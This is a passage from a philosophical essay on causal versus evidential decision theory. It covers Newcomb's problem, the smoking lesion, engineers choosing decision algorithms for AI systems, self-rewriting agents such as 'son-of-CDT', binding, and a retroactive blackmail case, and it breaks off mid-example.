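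Weatherson answers that if players with different beliefs about their own choices can't be compared, the original argument against two-boxing fails too, because it compares one-boxers with two-boxers. A player who knows that she follows the causal rule expects an empty box, and a player who knows that she follows the evidential rule expects a full one. Weatherson's answer seems right when the players know which rule they follow. Ahmed could restrict his argument to players who don't know, but Wells's evidential player pays the fee only because she does.

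### The poor one-boxers

Schwarz's blog post *Poor one-boxers* gets a similar result without a second stage. A pensioner cares only about how much money he can spend today. Every morning he receives his ordinary payment and then plays a small Newcomb game with a predictor that is about 99% accurate. The clear box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expects him to take only the opaque box. His ordinary payment is $1,000 if he took both boxes the day before and $100 if he took only the opaque one.

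He already has today's payment, so today's choice neither affects it nor gives him any evidence about it. The evidential rule therefore recommends one box and the causal rule recommends both, as usual. On most days a one-boxer has $200 to spend and a two-boxer has $1,010.

Schwarz thinks it would be unfair for two-boxers to taunt one-boxers for being poor in this case. A two-boxer takes both boxes for the extra $10, and the $1,000 that arrives the next morning has nothing to do with his reasons. The payment could just as easily have gone to one-boxers.

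The example comes close to the reversed Newcomb problem that Lewis thought impossible, but it doesn't contradict his argument, which concerns a prize the player wants when he chooses. Here the prize comes a day later, and the player who chooses doesn't care about tomorrow. If he did, the extra $900 would outweigh the $88 by which the evidential rule favours one-boxing today, and he would take both boxes under either rule.

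An evidentialist can object that a pensioner with $1,000 in his pocket and one with $100 have different evidence, so they don't face the same choice. This objection relies again on Ahmed's test, which leaves out the overall record.

### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to the evidential rule involves no predictor. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both a craving to smoke and cancer. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers because more of them have the lesion. Susan would enjoy smoking and wonders whether to abstain. Her choice can't affect whether she has the lesion, so the causal rule tells her to smoke. The evidential rule seems to tell her to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

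Suppose that the lesion always leads to cancer, that Susan values avoiding cancer at $1,000,000 and smoking at $1,000, and that a survey of 1,000 people found the following.

| | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| People without the craving | 1 of 100 (1%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Everyone | 81 of 260 (31%) | 27 of 740 (4%) |

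If Susan knows only the bottom row, smoking has an evidential value of about −$310,500 and abstaining about −$36,500, so she should abstain according to the evidential rule. But if everyone with the craving followed the rule, half of them would still get cancer, and each would have given up $1,000 worth of pleasure without any benefit.

The evidentialist replies that Susan has more information than the bottom row gives, because she can tell whether she has the craving. If she does, the chance that she has the lesion is 50% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth −$499,000 and abstaining −$500,000, so under the evidential rule she should smoke. If she has no craving, the chance is 1% either way, and smoking is again worth $1,000 more. Once she has taken the craving into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence, after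 the felt urge, and Arntzenius cites Ellery Eells's 1982 book for it.

The defence works well for Susan, but it depends on how the lesion operates. If the lesion influenced her decision in a way she couldn't detect by introspection, smoking would still be evidence that she had it, and she should still abstain under the evidential rule. A committed one-boxer might accept that verdict, since the lesion would then have the same role as the hidden neural property in Wells's version of Newcomb's problem.

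The defence would also undo the evidential case for one-boxing if a player could infer the forecast from her own leanings, which is why Neal stipulated that she can't. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies whether a sophisticated player could get the same result by examining her own beliefs and desires. Critics have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that she could not. Huttegger defends a modest version of the idea, on which rational deliberation, adequately described, breaks the correlation between the act and the state.

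Many people want to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, tries to get both answers without relying on the tickle defence. His theory represents the decision-maker as a computation that may be correlated with other computations. It recommends taking one box, but gives the same answer as the causal rule in Solomon's Problem, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion.

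### How much a track record can settle

In the survey, the non-smokers are far healthier than the smokers, and this was as foreseeable as the one-boxers' millions. Anyone who thinks Susan should smoke must therefore reject a simple comparison of the two groups' outcomes. The tickle defence gives evidentialists a principled way to reject it, but only by sorting people by what they know about themselves.

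Weatherson's game shows that two rules can differ in winnings for reasons that have little to do with their disagreement. A fair coin is flipped, and the player sees the result but a predictor doesn't. She announces "Up" or "Down", and the predictor, which has foreseen her plan for both heads and tails, tries to guess how the coin landed. After heads, she should announce Up on every theory, because Up pays at least 40 units and Down pays nothing. After tails, her average payoffs are as follows.

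| After tails | Predictor expected Up | Predictor expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

The evidential player compares 34 with 44 and chooses Down. Her announcement then always reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

Weatherson compares the evidential player with one who follows the causal theory that Gallow defends. On the measure that Chloe proposed, Up scores 34 − 22 = 12 and Down scores 44 − 40 = 4, so this second player chooses Up after tails as well. The predictor therefore learns nothing from her announcement and has to guess at random. She gets 40 or 400 after heads and 40 or 28 after tails, each equally often, for an average of 127. Other causal theories, including Arntzenius's, agree with the evidential rule about this game, so not every causal theory does this well.

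If we reduce the 400 to 50, both players act as before, but the causal player's average falls to 39.5 and the evidential player is ahead. The players disagree only about what to do after tails. The payoff that determines which of them gets richer is available only after heads, so it would be strange if it also determined which of them is right about tails.

Weatherson concludes from the game that evidentialists can't consistently use track records against their opponents, because some version of the causal rule beats theirs in some games. He doesn't offer the game as an argument against the evidential rule itself. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also argues that the one-boxers' expected riches don't vindicate evidential decision theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

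Adding up winnings across many games wouldn't settle the question either. The total would depend on how often each game came up. One rule would win more in a world with many predictors like Newcomb's, and another in a world full of Wells's coins and lights. These frequencies matter a great deal to someone who must pick an algorithm before the games begin, but they don't affect which choice is rational for a player who already knows which game she is in.

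## An engineer chooses an algorithm before the prediction

Suppose an engineer who accepts causal decision theory is building an AI system that will play Newcomb's problem once and give her the winnings. On Monday she gives it an algorithm. On Tuesday a predictor examines the finished system and prepares the boxes, and on Wednesday the system makes its choice. She can use either the causal algorithm, which will take both boxes, or one that will take only the opaque box. By examining the system, the predictor can predict its choice with 99% accuracy, whichever algorithm she uses.

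Her choice on Monday is an act, so the causal rule applies to it. For each algorithm, she asks how probable each forecast would be if she installed it, and what the system would win given that forecast.

U(install a) = Σ P(if she installed a, the forecast would be F) × winnings of a given F

- U(install the one-boxing algorithm) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- U(install the causal algorithm) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

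The causal rule therefore tells her not to install the causal algorithm, by a margin of $979,000.

These figures are the same as the evidential values of one-boxing and two-boxing, but the probabilities in them mean something different. In the evidential calculation, 99% measures how strongly a choice *indicates* what the forecast was. Here it is the probability that installing an algorithm would *cause* a matching forecast. She could check this by building many systems and tossing a coin on Monday to decide which algorithm each one got. 99% of the one-boxing systems would find a full box. If she instead tossed the coin on Wednesday to decide what each system took, and the predictor could not foresee the toss, systems that took one box and systems that took both would find a full box equally often. MacDermott and colleagues describe both experiments. Assigning acts at random, in a way the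 predictor can't anticipate, gives an agent the information it needs to apply the causal rule to acts, and assigning decision rules at random lets it apply the causal rule to decision rules.

The engineer still accepts all of causal decision theory. She judges acts by their effects, and she thinks that Wednesday's choice has no influence on the opaque box and that a system which takes only that box gives up $1,000 it could have had. On Monday she knowingly accepts that loss, because choosing such a system raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000 to her.

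She would most like a system that looks like a one-boxer on Tuesday and takes both boxes on Wednesday. If she found on Wednesday morning that she could send the system a new instruction, and the predictor had not allowed for this, then under the causal rule she should send it, because it would raise her expected winnings from $990,000 to $991,000. But she can't plan on this if the predictor is thorough. A system with a one-boxing algorithm and a receiver that will certainly override it is a two-boxing system, and a predictor that examines both the algorithm and the receiver will leave the box empty.

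An engineer who accepted evidential decision theory would also install the one-boxing algorithm, because installing it is good evidence of a full box as well as a cause of one. As long as the predictor makes its forecast after they have built the algorithm, the two engineers agree about what to build on Monday, even though they disagree about what is rational on Wednesday.

Predictors that examine the player are easier to imagine when the player is a machine. Neal points out that a predictor could copy the state of an AI system running on an ordinary digital computer. If the system deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, the predictor could run the copy in the same environment on a faster machine and predict the system's choice perfectly. A one-boxing algorithm would then yield $1,000,000 and a two-boxing algorithm $1,000.

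This kind of predictor complicates the case. By Neal's argument about simulated players, a system that follows the causal rule and assigns some probability to being the copy could have a causal reason to take one box, since the copy's choice determines what goes into the real box. If the causal algorithm reasons this way and values the money the original will win, it takes one box without the engineer having to design it to. Neal leaves open whether the correct choice is the same for an AI system as for a person. The rule and the algorithm are easier to separate if the predictor instead reads the system's code or weights and works out what it will do without creating anything the system could mistake for itself.

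### What causal theorists say about becoming a one-boxer

Writers on AI safety sometimes call the causal rule R_CDT and the causal algorithm P_CDT. The engineer accepts R_CDT but refuses to install P_CDT. Philosophers usually use "causal decision theory" to mean the rule, while people who design or worry about AI systems often use it to mean the algorithm. An argument against building a causal algorithm can therefore look like an argument against the causal rule. Most people who accept R_CDT would not recommend building systems that run P_CDT in a world with predictors.

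Elga's *Newcomb University* describes Professor Causey, who works in a building where the electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches and predict whether that person will touch them. If an outlet predicts that Causey will touch it, it shocks him if he does and gives him a slightly worse shock from a distance if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't touch it, it plays a pleasant melody if he does and does nothing if he doesn't. Touching the outlet is better in both cases, and the outlet's program is fixed by the time he decides. So Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock each time, while visitors who walk past feel nothing.

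In a footnote, Elga lists replies that causal theorists can make. One is that everyone should agree that a person who expects to be near many such outlets would benefit from turning himself into someone who leaves them alone. Critics may fairly blame Causey for not doing this, or for staying in a department full of such outlets. But according to the reply, even if these criticisms are true, "they do not count against causal decision theory".

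The causal rule itself supports the advice to change. The outlets that Causey will pass tomorrow have not scanned him yet, so any change he makes to his habits tonight will affect what they predict. His difficulty is practical, since people can't replace their way of making decisions overnight, but the engineer does not face this difficulty on Monday.

### Three calculations on one graph

The graph below is a simplified version of MacDermott and colleagues' causal graph of Newcomb's problem, using the terms of the engineer's case.

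```
             +--> prediction --> contents of the box --+
             |                                         |
algorithm ---+                                         +--> money
             |                                         |
             +--> act ---------------------------------+
```

Each arrow stands for a causal influence. As two-boxers insist, no arrow leads from the act to the prediction. The act and the prediction still tend to match because the algorithm causes both.

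The evidential calculation treats the act as something the agent has learned. From taking one box, the agent infers that it probably has a one-boxing algorithm, and so that the box is probably full. The causal calculation treats the act as set by something outside the graph. This removes the arrow from the algorithm to the act, so the act no longer carries any information about the algorithm or the box, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead.

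In a third calculation, something sets the *algorithm*. The arrows from the algorithm to the act and to the prediction stay in place, so the act and the prediction change together, and one-boxing wins. The engineer makes this calculation on Monday. It is as causal as the second, since both work out what would happen after an intervention, but here the intervention is one step earlier in the causal chain.

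MacDermott and colleagues treat the third calculation as a decision theory that an agent could follow while facing the boxes, and call it "updateless" causal decision theory. They argue that an agent that acts as it would ideally have committed itself to act gets the same results as one that really made the commitment. A causal theorist can accept everything in the graph and still object to this use of it. The engineer can set the algorithm on Monday, but by Wednesday the algorithm has already affected the prediction, and only the act is left for the system to settle. On the causal theorist's view, the third calculation is for choosing what to build, and the second is for determining which act is rational once the system is built.

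### What happens if everyone gets the same theory

Sjölander proposes a measure for comparing whole decision theories. He complains that people often claim one theory does better than another without saying what doing better means. Average winnings among those who take one box, or the average if everyone were to take one box, won't serve as the measure, because both evaluate acts and neither mentions the theory that produced them. He imagines a policy-maker who can change how people make decisions, for instance through education, and asks which theory she should promote. The measure is

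E(U(d)) = the average payoff if the decision theory of everyone in the population were set to d

This is also a causal quantity, because it describes what happens when we intervene on decision theories. An engineer whose system will go to thousands of customers is in much the same position as the policy-maker.

For many problems the measure favours the causal theory. Sjölander proves that it does at least as well as any theory that tells everyone to perform the same act, if two conditions hold. The agents must have correct beliefs about the averages that their theory tells them to compare, and the theory must affect their payoffs only through the acts it leads them to perform. The second condition can fail in ordinary ways. For example, he suggests that following the causal theory might make people too introspective and so less happy, even if they always chose well.

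Newcomb's problem violates the second condition if the predictor responds to a player's decision theory. Sjölander includes an arrow from the theory to the prediction, because a predictor might measure things that a person's theory affects, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. A theory can then change what is in the box as well as what the player takes. Writing x for the small prize and z for the large one, the average payoff is

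E(U(d)) = x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × [1 − P(forecast of two-boxing under d)]

Under the causal theory everyone takes both boxes, and under the evidential theory everyone takes one, as long as the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which a forecast of two-boxing is more probable if everyone has the causal theory than if everyone has the evidential one. The causal theory then gains x from the clear boxes and loses z × Δ from the opaque ones, so it does better only when

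Δ < x/z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the limit is 0.001. The engineer's predictor forecasts two-boxing for 99% of causal systems and 1% of one-boxing systems, so Δ is 0.98. Compared with the one-boxing algorithm, the causal algorithm gains $1,000 and loses an expected $980,000, so its expected payoff is $979,000 lower.

Sjölander also proposes a theory of his own, personal decision theory, which tells an agent to maximise its best estimate of its own payoff instead of the population's average. It takes both boxes as well, and on his assumptions it earns the same as the causal theory. (The sentence that introduces this result in his paper has "CDT or EDT" where the equation has the causal and the personal theory. His proof agrees with the equation.)

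Δ can be small even when the predictor is accurate. Take the 2,000 people who played Newcomb's problem earlier, half of them one-boxers, and suppose that the predictor predicted from age alone. Nearly all the older people took one box and nearly all the younger people took both, so it was right 99% of the time and filled 1,000 of the 2,000 boxes. Now suppose a policy-maker had trained everyone to follow the same theory before the game. The training would have changed nobody's age, so the predictor would have filled the same 1,000 boxes. The players would have averaged $500,000 if they had all taken one box and $501,000 if they had all taken both. Δ is zero here, and the causal theory is the better one to teach.

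The figure of 0.001 appeared earlier as the threshold for a different quantity. The evidential rule favours one-boxing when the proportion of full boxes is more than 0.001 higher among one-boxers than among two-boxers. Teaching or installing a one-boxing theory raises expected winnings when it causes the probability of a full box to rise by more than 0.001. When the predictor goes by age, the first difference is 0.98 and the second is zero. So the engineer can't work out what to install from a record of predictions, however impressive, unless she also knows what the predictor looks at.

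She doesn't need to be sure that the predictor will examine the system itself. Suppose she gives this a probability of r, and otherwise expects the prediction to depend on something her choice of algorithm doesn't affect, such as the name of her company. Installing the one-boxing algorithm then raises the chance of a full box by 0.98 × r, which is worth more than $1,000 once r exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about one in a thousand. A player who suspected a trapdoor under the opaque box needed the same degree of suspicion for the causal rule to favor taking one box. Few people suspect trapdoors, but an engineer who sells software has good reason to think that someone may study the software before deciding how to deal with it.

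### Algorithms that toss a coin

So far, Sjölander assumes that a theory prescribes the same act for everyone, and that two theories leading to the same act affect the prediction in the same way. The evidential theory's reasoning then gives it no advantage, since a system containing only the instruction "take one box" would earn just as much. But an algorithm that takes both boxes with some probability p and one box the rest of the time might earn more than one that always takes one box or always takes both.

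If q(p) is the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing from such a system, its average winnings are

$1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × [1 − q(p)]

Raising p by one percentage point adds $10 from the clear box. If it also makes a forecast of two-boxing one percentage point more likely, it costs $10,000. In general, raising p pays as long as the slope of q is below x/z, which is again 0.001. The best algorithm therefore never takes both boxes if the slope is always above 0.001, and always takes both if the slope is always below it. In other cases, according to Sjölander, the best algorithm randomises with the p at which the slope equals 0.001.

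So the best algorithm depends on how the predictor treats systems that randomise. Nozick stipulated that it leaves the box empty for them. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while thinking about the problem. He also mentions Scott Aaronson's suggestion that the predictor could fill the box with the same probability that the player takes one box. Another convention he mentions counts a forecast of one-boxing as correct if the player is at least as likely to take one box as two. The table gives the best algorithm for each of these predictors and one other, assuming that they read the system perfectly but can't foresee the output of its source of randomness.

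| What the predictor does | Best probability of taking both boxes | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty if the system randomises | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Fills the box with probability 1 − p | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Runs three copies, each with its own random numbers, and goes by the majority | About 1 in 6,000 | $1,000,000.08 |
| Fills the box if the system is more likely to take one box than both | Just under ½ | Just under $1,000,500 |

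The second row also applies if the predictor runs a single copy that draws its own random numbers, since the copy takes one box with probability 1 − p.

In the third row, the predictor expects two-boxing when at least two of the three copies take both boxes, so q(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which is almost flat when p is tiny. A system that occasionally takes both boxes gains a little money from the clear box, and two copies hardly ever take both boxes at the same time. Neal similarly finds that a human player may do best by choosing at random if she knows that the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations of her.

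These cases also show that the slope condition alone does not identify the best algorithm. For the predictor with three copies, the slope equals 0.001 at two values of p. One is the best algorithm, and the other, very close to p = 1, is the worst, earning eight cents less than always taking both boxes. For the predictor in the last row, q is flat except for a jump at one half. An engineer who looked only at the slope on either side of the jump would conclude that the system should always take both boxes, which would earn her $1,000. She also has to compare the total winnings.

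Randomising is worth at most $500 to her in any of these games, while choosing a system that usually takes one box is worth almost $1 million.

### When the system will face more than one kind of game

Although the evidential algorithm takes one box in Newcomb's problem, it does badly in the baseball bets. It backs the Red Sox whether the predictor announces that its bet will win or lose, and it loses 70 cents a game on average. The causal algorithm backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents. If the system will face both kinds of game, the engineer can do better than either algorithm by installing one that takes one box and bets on the Yankees.

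| Algorithm | One Newcomb game | One baseball bet | One Newcomb game and 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (takes both boxes, backs the Yankees) | $11,000 | +$0.70 | $11,700 |
| Evidential (takes one box, backs the Red Sox) | $990,000 | −$0.70 | $989,300 |
| Mixed (takes one box, backs the Yankees) | $990,000 | +$0.70 | $990,700 |

The causal algorithm earns more than the evidential one when there are more than about 700,000 bets for every Newcomb game, and less when there are fewer. The mixed algorithm earns more than either in any world with at least one game of each kind.

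Both engineers would choose an algorithm that always bets on the Yankees. Before the announcement, that bet is worth 70 cents by both the causal and the evidential rule. The evidential engineer installs the algorithm on Monday, before any announcement, so she wants it to back the Yankees whatever is announced. Both engineers therefore install an algorithm that will sometimes act irrationally by their own rule. The causal engineer's system will leave $1,000 in a clear box, and the evidential engineer's system will bet on the Yankees after the announcement, when a Yankees win would pay less than the alternative.

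Wells noticed that a causal bettor who knows which way she is leaning may waver between the teams, so the 70 cents in the table's first row depends on Arntzenius's assumption that she has no opinion about her own bet. The mixed algorithm has the further advantage of not needing this assumption, because it follows a fixed instruction to back the Yankees without reasoning about the announcement.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a similar pair of games to argue for functional decision theory, which says that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, including in a predictor's model. In their example, quoted in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, and they say we should expect an agent that takes one box and smokes to do best. A causal theorist can agree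 that this is the agent to build without concluding that taking one box is the rational act, or that functional decision theory is the only way to get such an agent.

### Changing what the system wants

The engineer can also keep the causal algorithm and change the system's goals. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to gain as much as possible over its lifetime. His answer for a world like ours is "a CDT agent who cares what happens to others".

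His example is blackmail. Donald would rather pay hush money than have his secret come out, and Stormy knows this, so she stands to gain by blackmailing him. If Donald were so proud that he would rather ruin Stormy along with himself than give in, refusing would be the best act by his own values. A blackmailer who knew that would leave him alone. Donald would still follow the causal rule, but other people would treat him differently because he wanted different things.

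Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He accepts this because he thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. An engineer who knows that her system will face the predictor can't rely on that rarity, but she could still use his method. Suppose she builds a system that runs the causal algorithm but subtracts $2,000 for opening the clear box. Whatever is in the opaque box, the system now values taking both boxes at $1,000 less than taking only the opaque one, so it takes only the opaque box. The predictor foresees this, and the engineer can expect $990,000.

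In this design, the system never violates the causal rule, judged by its own goals. The engineer has changed the system's goals instead of its algorithm, and those goals no longer exactly match hers, since she has nothing against clear boxes. The method is also limited in practice because she has to know in advance which acts to make unattractive, and by how much. A dislike of clear boxes would cost her money in any game where the clear box held $1,500 and nobody had predicted anything.

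### The best algorithm depends on the world

No algorithm is best in every situation. Schwarz imagines someone who punishes agents for following functional decision theory by offering them only bad options, while offering excellent ones to agents who follow causal decision theory. An engineer who expected to deal with this person would be wise to install a different algorithm from functional decision theory. We can construct a similar case against any algorithm by supposing that somebody pays a million dollars to every system that runs a different one. These cases violate Sjölander's second condition, that a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it leads to, because the payoffs depend directly on which algorithm the agent runs.

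So high winnings in a given world are not enough to show which acts are rational. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes in a world like ours if they followed functional decision theory. He still thinks the theory gives "insane recommendations" about particular acts, such as refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 when refusal means ruin and no one will ever attempt blackmail again.

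MacAskill also holds that the best theory for an agent to run "depends crucially on what the world is like". He considers which theory he would want his child to follow. If people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, as in the smoking lesion problem, he would hope that she followed the evidential theory.

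In the second example, hoping that the daughter has a theory is different from giving it to her. If people with the gene tend to smoke, her father would be glad to learn that she had a theory on which she should abstain. But choosing her theory for her would not change her genes, so by the causal rule he should give her one that lets her enjoy smoking, which is harmless in this story. An engineer also chooses, so she should ask which algorithm would have the best effects if she installed it, not which one she would be most pleased to find already installed.

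Computing power also limits the engineer. MacAskill says he is glad that he doesn't run any of the three theories, because no brain could do the calculations at every moment. Even when he works out an expected value explicitly, he ignores most of the possible acts and states of the world, since considering them all would take years. He concludes that a serious answer to what to code into an AI system would be "far messier" than any theory philosophers have named.

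The mixed algorithm in the table consists of two instructions, one for each game. It costs almost nothing to run, but it gives no instruction for a third game that the engineer did not foresee. She could instead install a general procedure that works out, for every situation, which response she would have wanted to install before anyone made a prediction. That would cover new games, but the system would have to work out who had examined it, when, and what they had looked for. This could easily cost more than the amount at stake. If the algorithm spent more than $1.40 of computing time on each baseball bet, it would leave her poorer than one that always backed the wrong team.

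## A prediction made before the algorithm was installed

Suppose now that the predictor fills the boxes on Sunday, a day before the engineer installs anything. It has never seen the system, so it uses her correspondence and records of her earlier designs to predict which algorithm she will install, then infers what the system will do on Wednesday. It could still be right 99% of the time.

On Monday she makes the same kind of calculation as before but gets a different answer. Nothing she installs can change what went into the box on Sunday, so the probability q that the box is full is the same for both algorithms.

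- U(install the one-boxing algorithm) = q × $1,000,000
- U(install the causal algorithm) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the prediction is made before the algorithm is installed, Sjölander's diagram of Newcomb's problem no longer has an arrow from the decision theory to the prediction. His Δ is then zero, as it was for the predictor that based its predictions on age.

```
          +--> records --> prediction --> contents --+
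          |                                          |
habits ---+                                          +--> money
          |                                          |
          +--> algorithm --> act --------------------+
```

The engineer's habits shape both the records and her choice on Monday, so the forecast and the algorithm tend to match, but the algorithm does not affect the forecast. Choosing an algorithm is now itself a Newcomb problem, and the causal rule favours a two-boxing algorithm on Monday for the same reason that it favours two-boxing on Wednesday.

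### An agent that rewrites itself at 7pm

In an online discussion, Yudkowsky used an agent that can rewrite its own code, and so acts as its own engineer, to show what the causal rule recommends when some predictions were made before the rewrite. The agent starts out with the causal algorithm, expects to play Newcomb's problem later, and gets a chance to rewrite itself at 7pm. If a predictor reads its code after 7pm, an instruction to take one box will cause that predictor to fill the box, so the agent writes that instruction. If a predictor read its code at 6:59, the rewrite comes too late to affect the prediction, so the agent adds an exception to take both boxes in that game. Yudkowsky called the result "crippleware", meaning a deliberately limited version of his own theory.

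Another participant objected that the agent has no motive to write the exception. A predictor that understood the code at 6:59 would have foreseen the rewrite, so an agent that rewrote itself to take one box in every game would find the box full. Yudkowsky replied that a causal agent treats the 6:59 forecast as fixed, so the exception is worth an extra $1,000 to it whatever the forecast was. An agent that took the predictor's foresight into account would already take one box and would not need to rewrite itself.

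Forum writers call the algorithm that the agent writes "son-of-CDT". In Newcomb's problem, this successor algorithm has two instructions:

- Take one box if the prediction depends causally on the installed code.
- Take both boxes if it does not.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give the general version. A causal agent that can rewrite itself at time t should adopt whatever way of acting would have the best effects as judged at t, and keep to it from then on. If a policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every possible observation, the successor follows the policy π with the highest value of

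U_t(π) = Σ P_t(if π were installed at t, o would follow) × u(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, and P_t is the agent's probabilities at t. The formula also applies when the successor can't tell what the predictor looked at. A chance of about one in a thousand that the predictor read the new code is enough to favour one-boxing, as with the engineer who wasn't sure anyone would examine her system.

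Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that the moment when the causal agent wrote the code has "magical significance" for its successor, and that every later agent in the line inherits the same moment. Suppose the original agent writes its successor at 7pm, a predictor reads the successor's code at 8pm, and the successor can rewrite itself at 9pm. By 9pm the forecast is fixed, so an ordinary causal agent would rewrite itself to take both boxes in that game. But a predictor that found this plan in the code at 8pm would leave the opaque box empty. At 7pm the original agent can still prevent that, and doing so is worth $999,000 to it, so it writes a successor that will keep 7pm as its cut-off through any number of rewrites.

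### Ten games, five of them already decided

Suppose the engineer's system will play ten games, and a perfect reader packs the boxes for all of them. For five games, the reader packs the boxes after reading the installed code. For the other five, it packed them before the installation, using records that showed exactly which algorithm the engineer would choose. The system can tell the two kinds of game apart.

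Let F be the total amount in the five older opaque boxes. F is either $5,000,000 or nothing, because the reader made the same forecast for all five.

| Algorithm | Five newer games | Five older games, causal calculation | Five older games, evidential calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxing | $5,000,000 | F | $5,000,000 |
| Always two-boxing | $5,000 | F + $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Successor | $5,000,000 | F + $5,000 | $5,000 |

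By the causal calculation, the successor earns $5,000 more than always one-boxing would, whatever F is. It earns $4,995,000 more than always two-boxing would, because installing it causes the five newer boxes to be filled.

An engineer who accepts the evidential rule treats her own choice as evidence about the old records. She reasons like Eve, an evidential agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), who takes one box because doing so is a sign that she is the kind of person who gets rich. If the engineer installs the algorithm that always takes one box, she can infer that the records indicated she would and that the older boxes are full. She expects $10,000,000 from always one-boxing, $5,005,000 from the successor and $10,000 from always two-boxing.

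A causal engineer who is sure that she will install the successor also expects it to earn $5,005,000, since she infers that the older boxes are empty. The two engineers disagree about what always one-boxing would have earned. The causal engineer thinks it would have earned $5,000,000, because the older boxes would have been empty anyway.

This disagreement can matter even when the records are imperfect. If they allow only a 60% accurate forecast, always one-boxing is still ahead by $199,000 in each older game on the evidential calculation, or $995,000 over the five.

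Each side can point to data that would support it. In a survey of many engineers who had faced the perfect reader, those who chose always one-boxing would be almost twice as rich as those who chose the successor. But if a coin toss the reader couldn't foresee had decided what each engineer installed, those who got the successor would have averaged $5,000 more.

If the evidential engineer had read the records and worked out the forecast herself, her choice would tell her nothing new about the older boxes, so she would want the system to take both boxes in those games. Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses an evidential agent who has settled beliefs from the start about what is in the boxes. She takes both, and she never expected one-boxing to make her rich. The evidential rule therefore also leads to a cut-off, but it depends on what the installer already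 knows, while the causal cut-off depends on what she can affect.

### Commitments that come too late

Philosophers use "binding" for an irrevocable commitment to a future course of action. An agent that can bind itself has much the same advantage as an engineer who can choose an algorithm. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne proposed that a bad result shouldn't count against a theory if the theory gives it only for agents who can't bind themselves.

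Meacham points out that this proposal helps the evidential rule more than the causal one. An evidential bettor who could bind herself before the announcement about the baseball game would commit to betting on the Yankees and make as much money as the causal bettor. A causal player who could bind herself would also do well in Newcomb's problem, but only if she did so before the prediction. Meacham imagines a predictor that makes its forecast before the player is born. Nothing she does can affect that forecast, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 even though she can bind herself.

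The defence that a causal theorist can always install a better algorithm therefore answers the complaint about foreseeable poverty for the newer games but not for the older ones. Meacham rejects the proposal about binding, so he doesn't treat the case as a decisive argument for the evidential rule. He also thinks a causal agent who can bind herself has no reason to regret her rule by its own standard, because no other strategy would have had better effects from where she started.

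Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who knows about the game before the prediction should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. She later takes one box without deciding to, because she is only carrying out her plan. But in the usual version of the problem, the player first hears about the game after the predictor has packed the boxes. Binding herself then would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. She could have gained only by binding herself earlier, without knowing she would ever meet a predictor. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and cites Wolfgang Spohn as recommending it.

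Schwarz doubts that binding oneself to one-boxing is good advice in general, and gives a game called Newcomb's Revenge as a counterexample. A demon tries to find out what the player would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there and leaves it empty if she would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, so players who have bound themselves to one-boxing in the original game get $1,000, and players who would two-box there get $1,001,000. Someone who played each game once against perfect predictors would get a total of $1,001,000 as a committed one-boxer and $1,002,000 as a two-boxer.

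A reader objected in the comments that people often reward others for being trustworthy, whereas demons like Schwarz's are rare. Schwarz agreed that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money or prison years. But he thinks real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation, which changes the payoffs. Still, the objection seems right that people who reward trustworthiness are more common than such demons. A designer who expects other people to study her system has more reason to prepare for partners who want reliability than for demons who punish it.

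The Revenge game shows that the successor's two instructions are a simplification. They are correct when a forecast affects only the game it is about. If the installed code may also affect a Revenge game, the successor has to compare whole policies, and it could take both boxes even when the predictor had read its new code.

### Retroactive blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe a case in which an opponent can use the cut-off to take money from the agent. This may seem a more serious complaint against an algorithm than losing $5,000,000 that somebody put out of reach before the installation.

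The agent is a wealthy AI system. A researcher can release a virus that would cost the system and the researcher $150 million each, unless the system pays $100 million to have it switched off. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. In ordinary blackmail, the researcher reads the code that the system will be running, so a causal agent that can rewrite itself in time rewrites itself to refuse. In the retroactive version, the researcher has a copy of the system's original code. The system knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, but the researcher predicts the rewrite from the original code.

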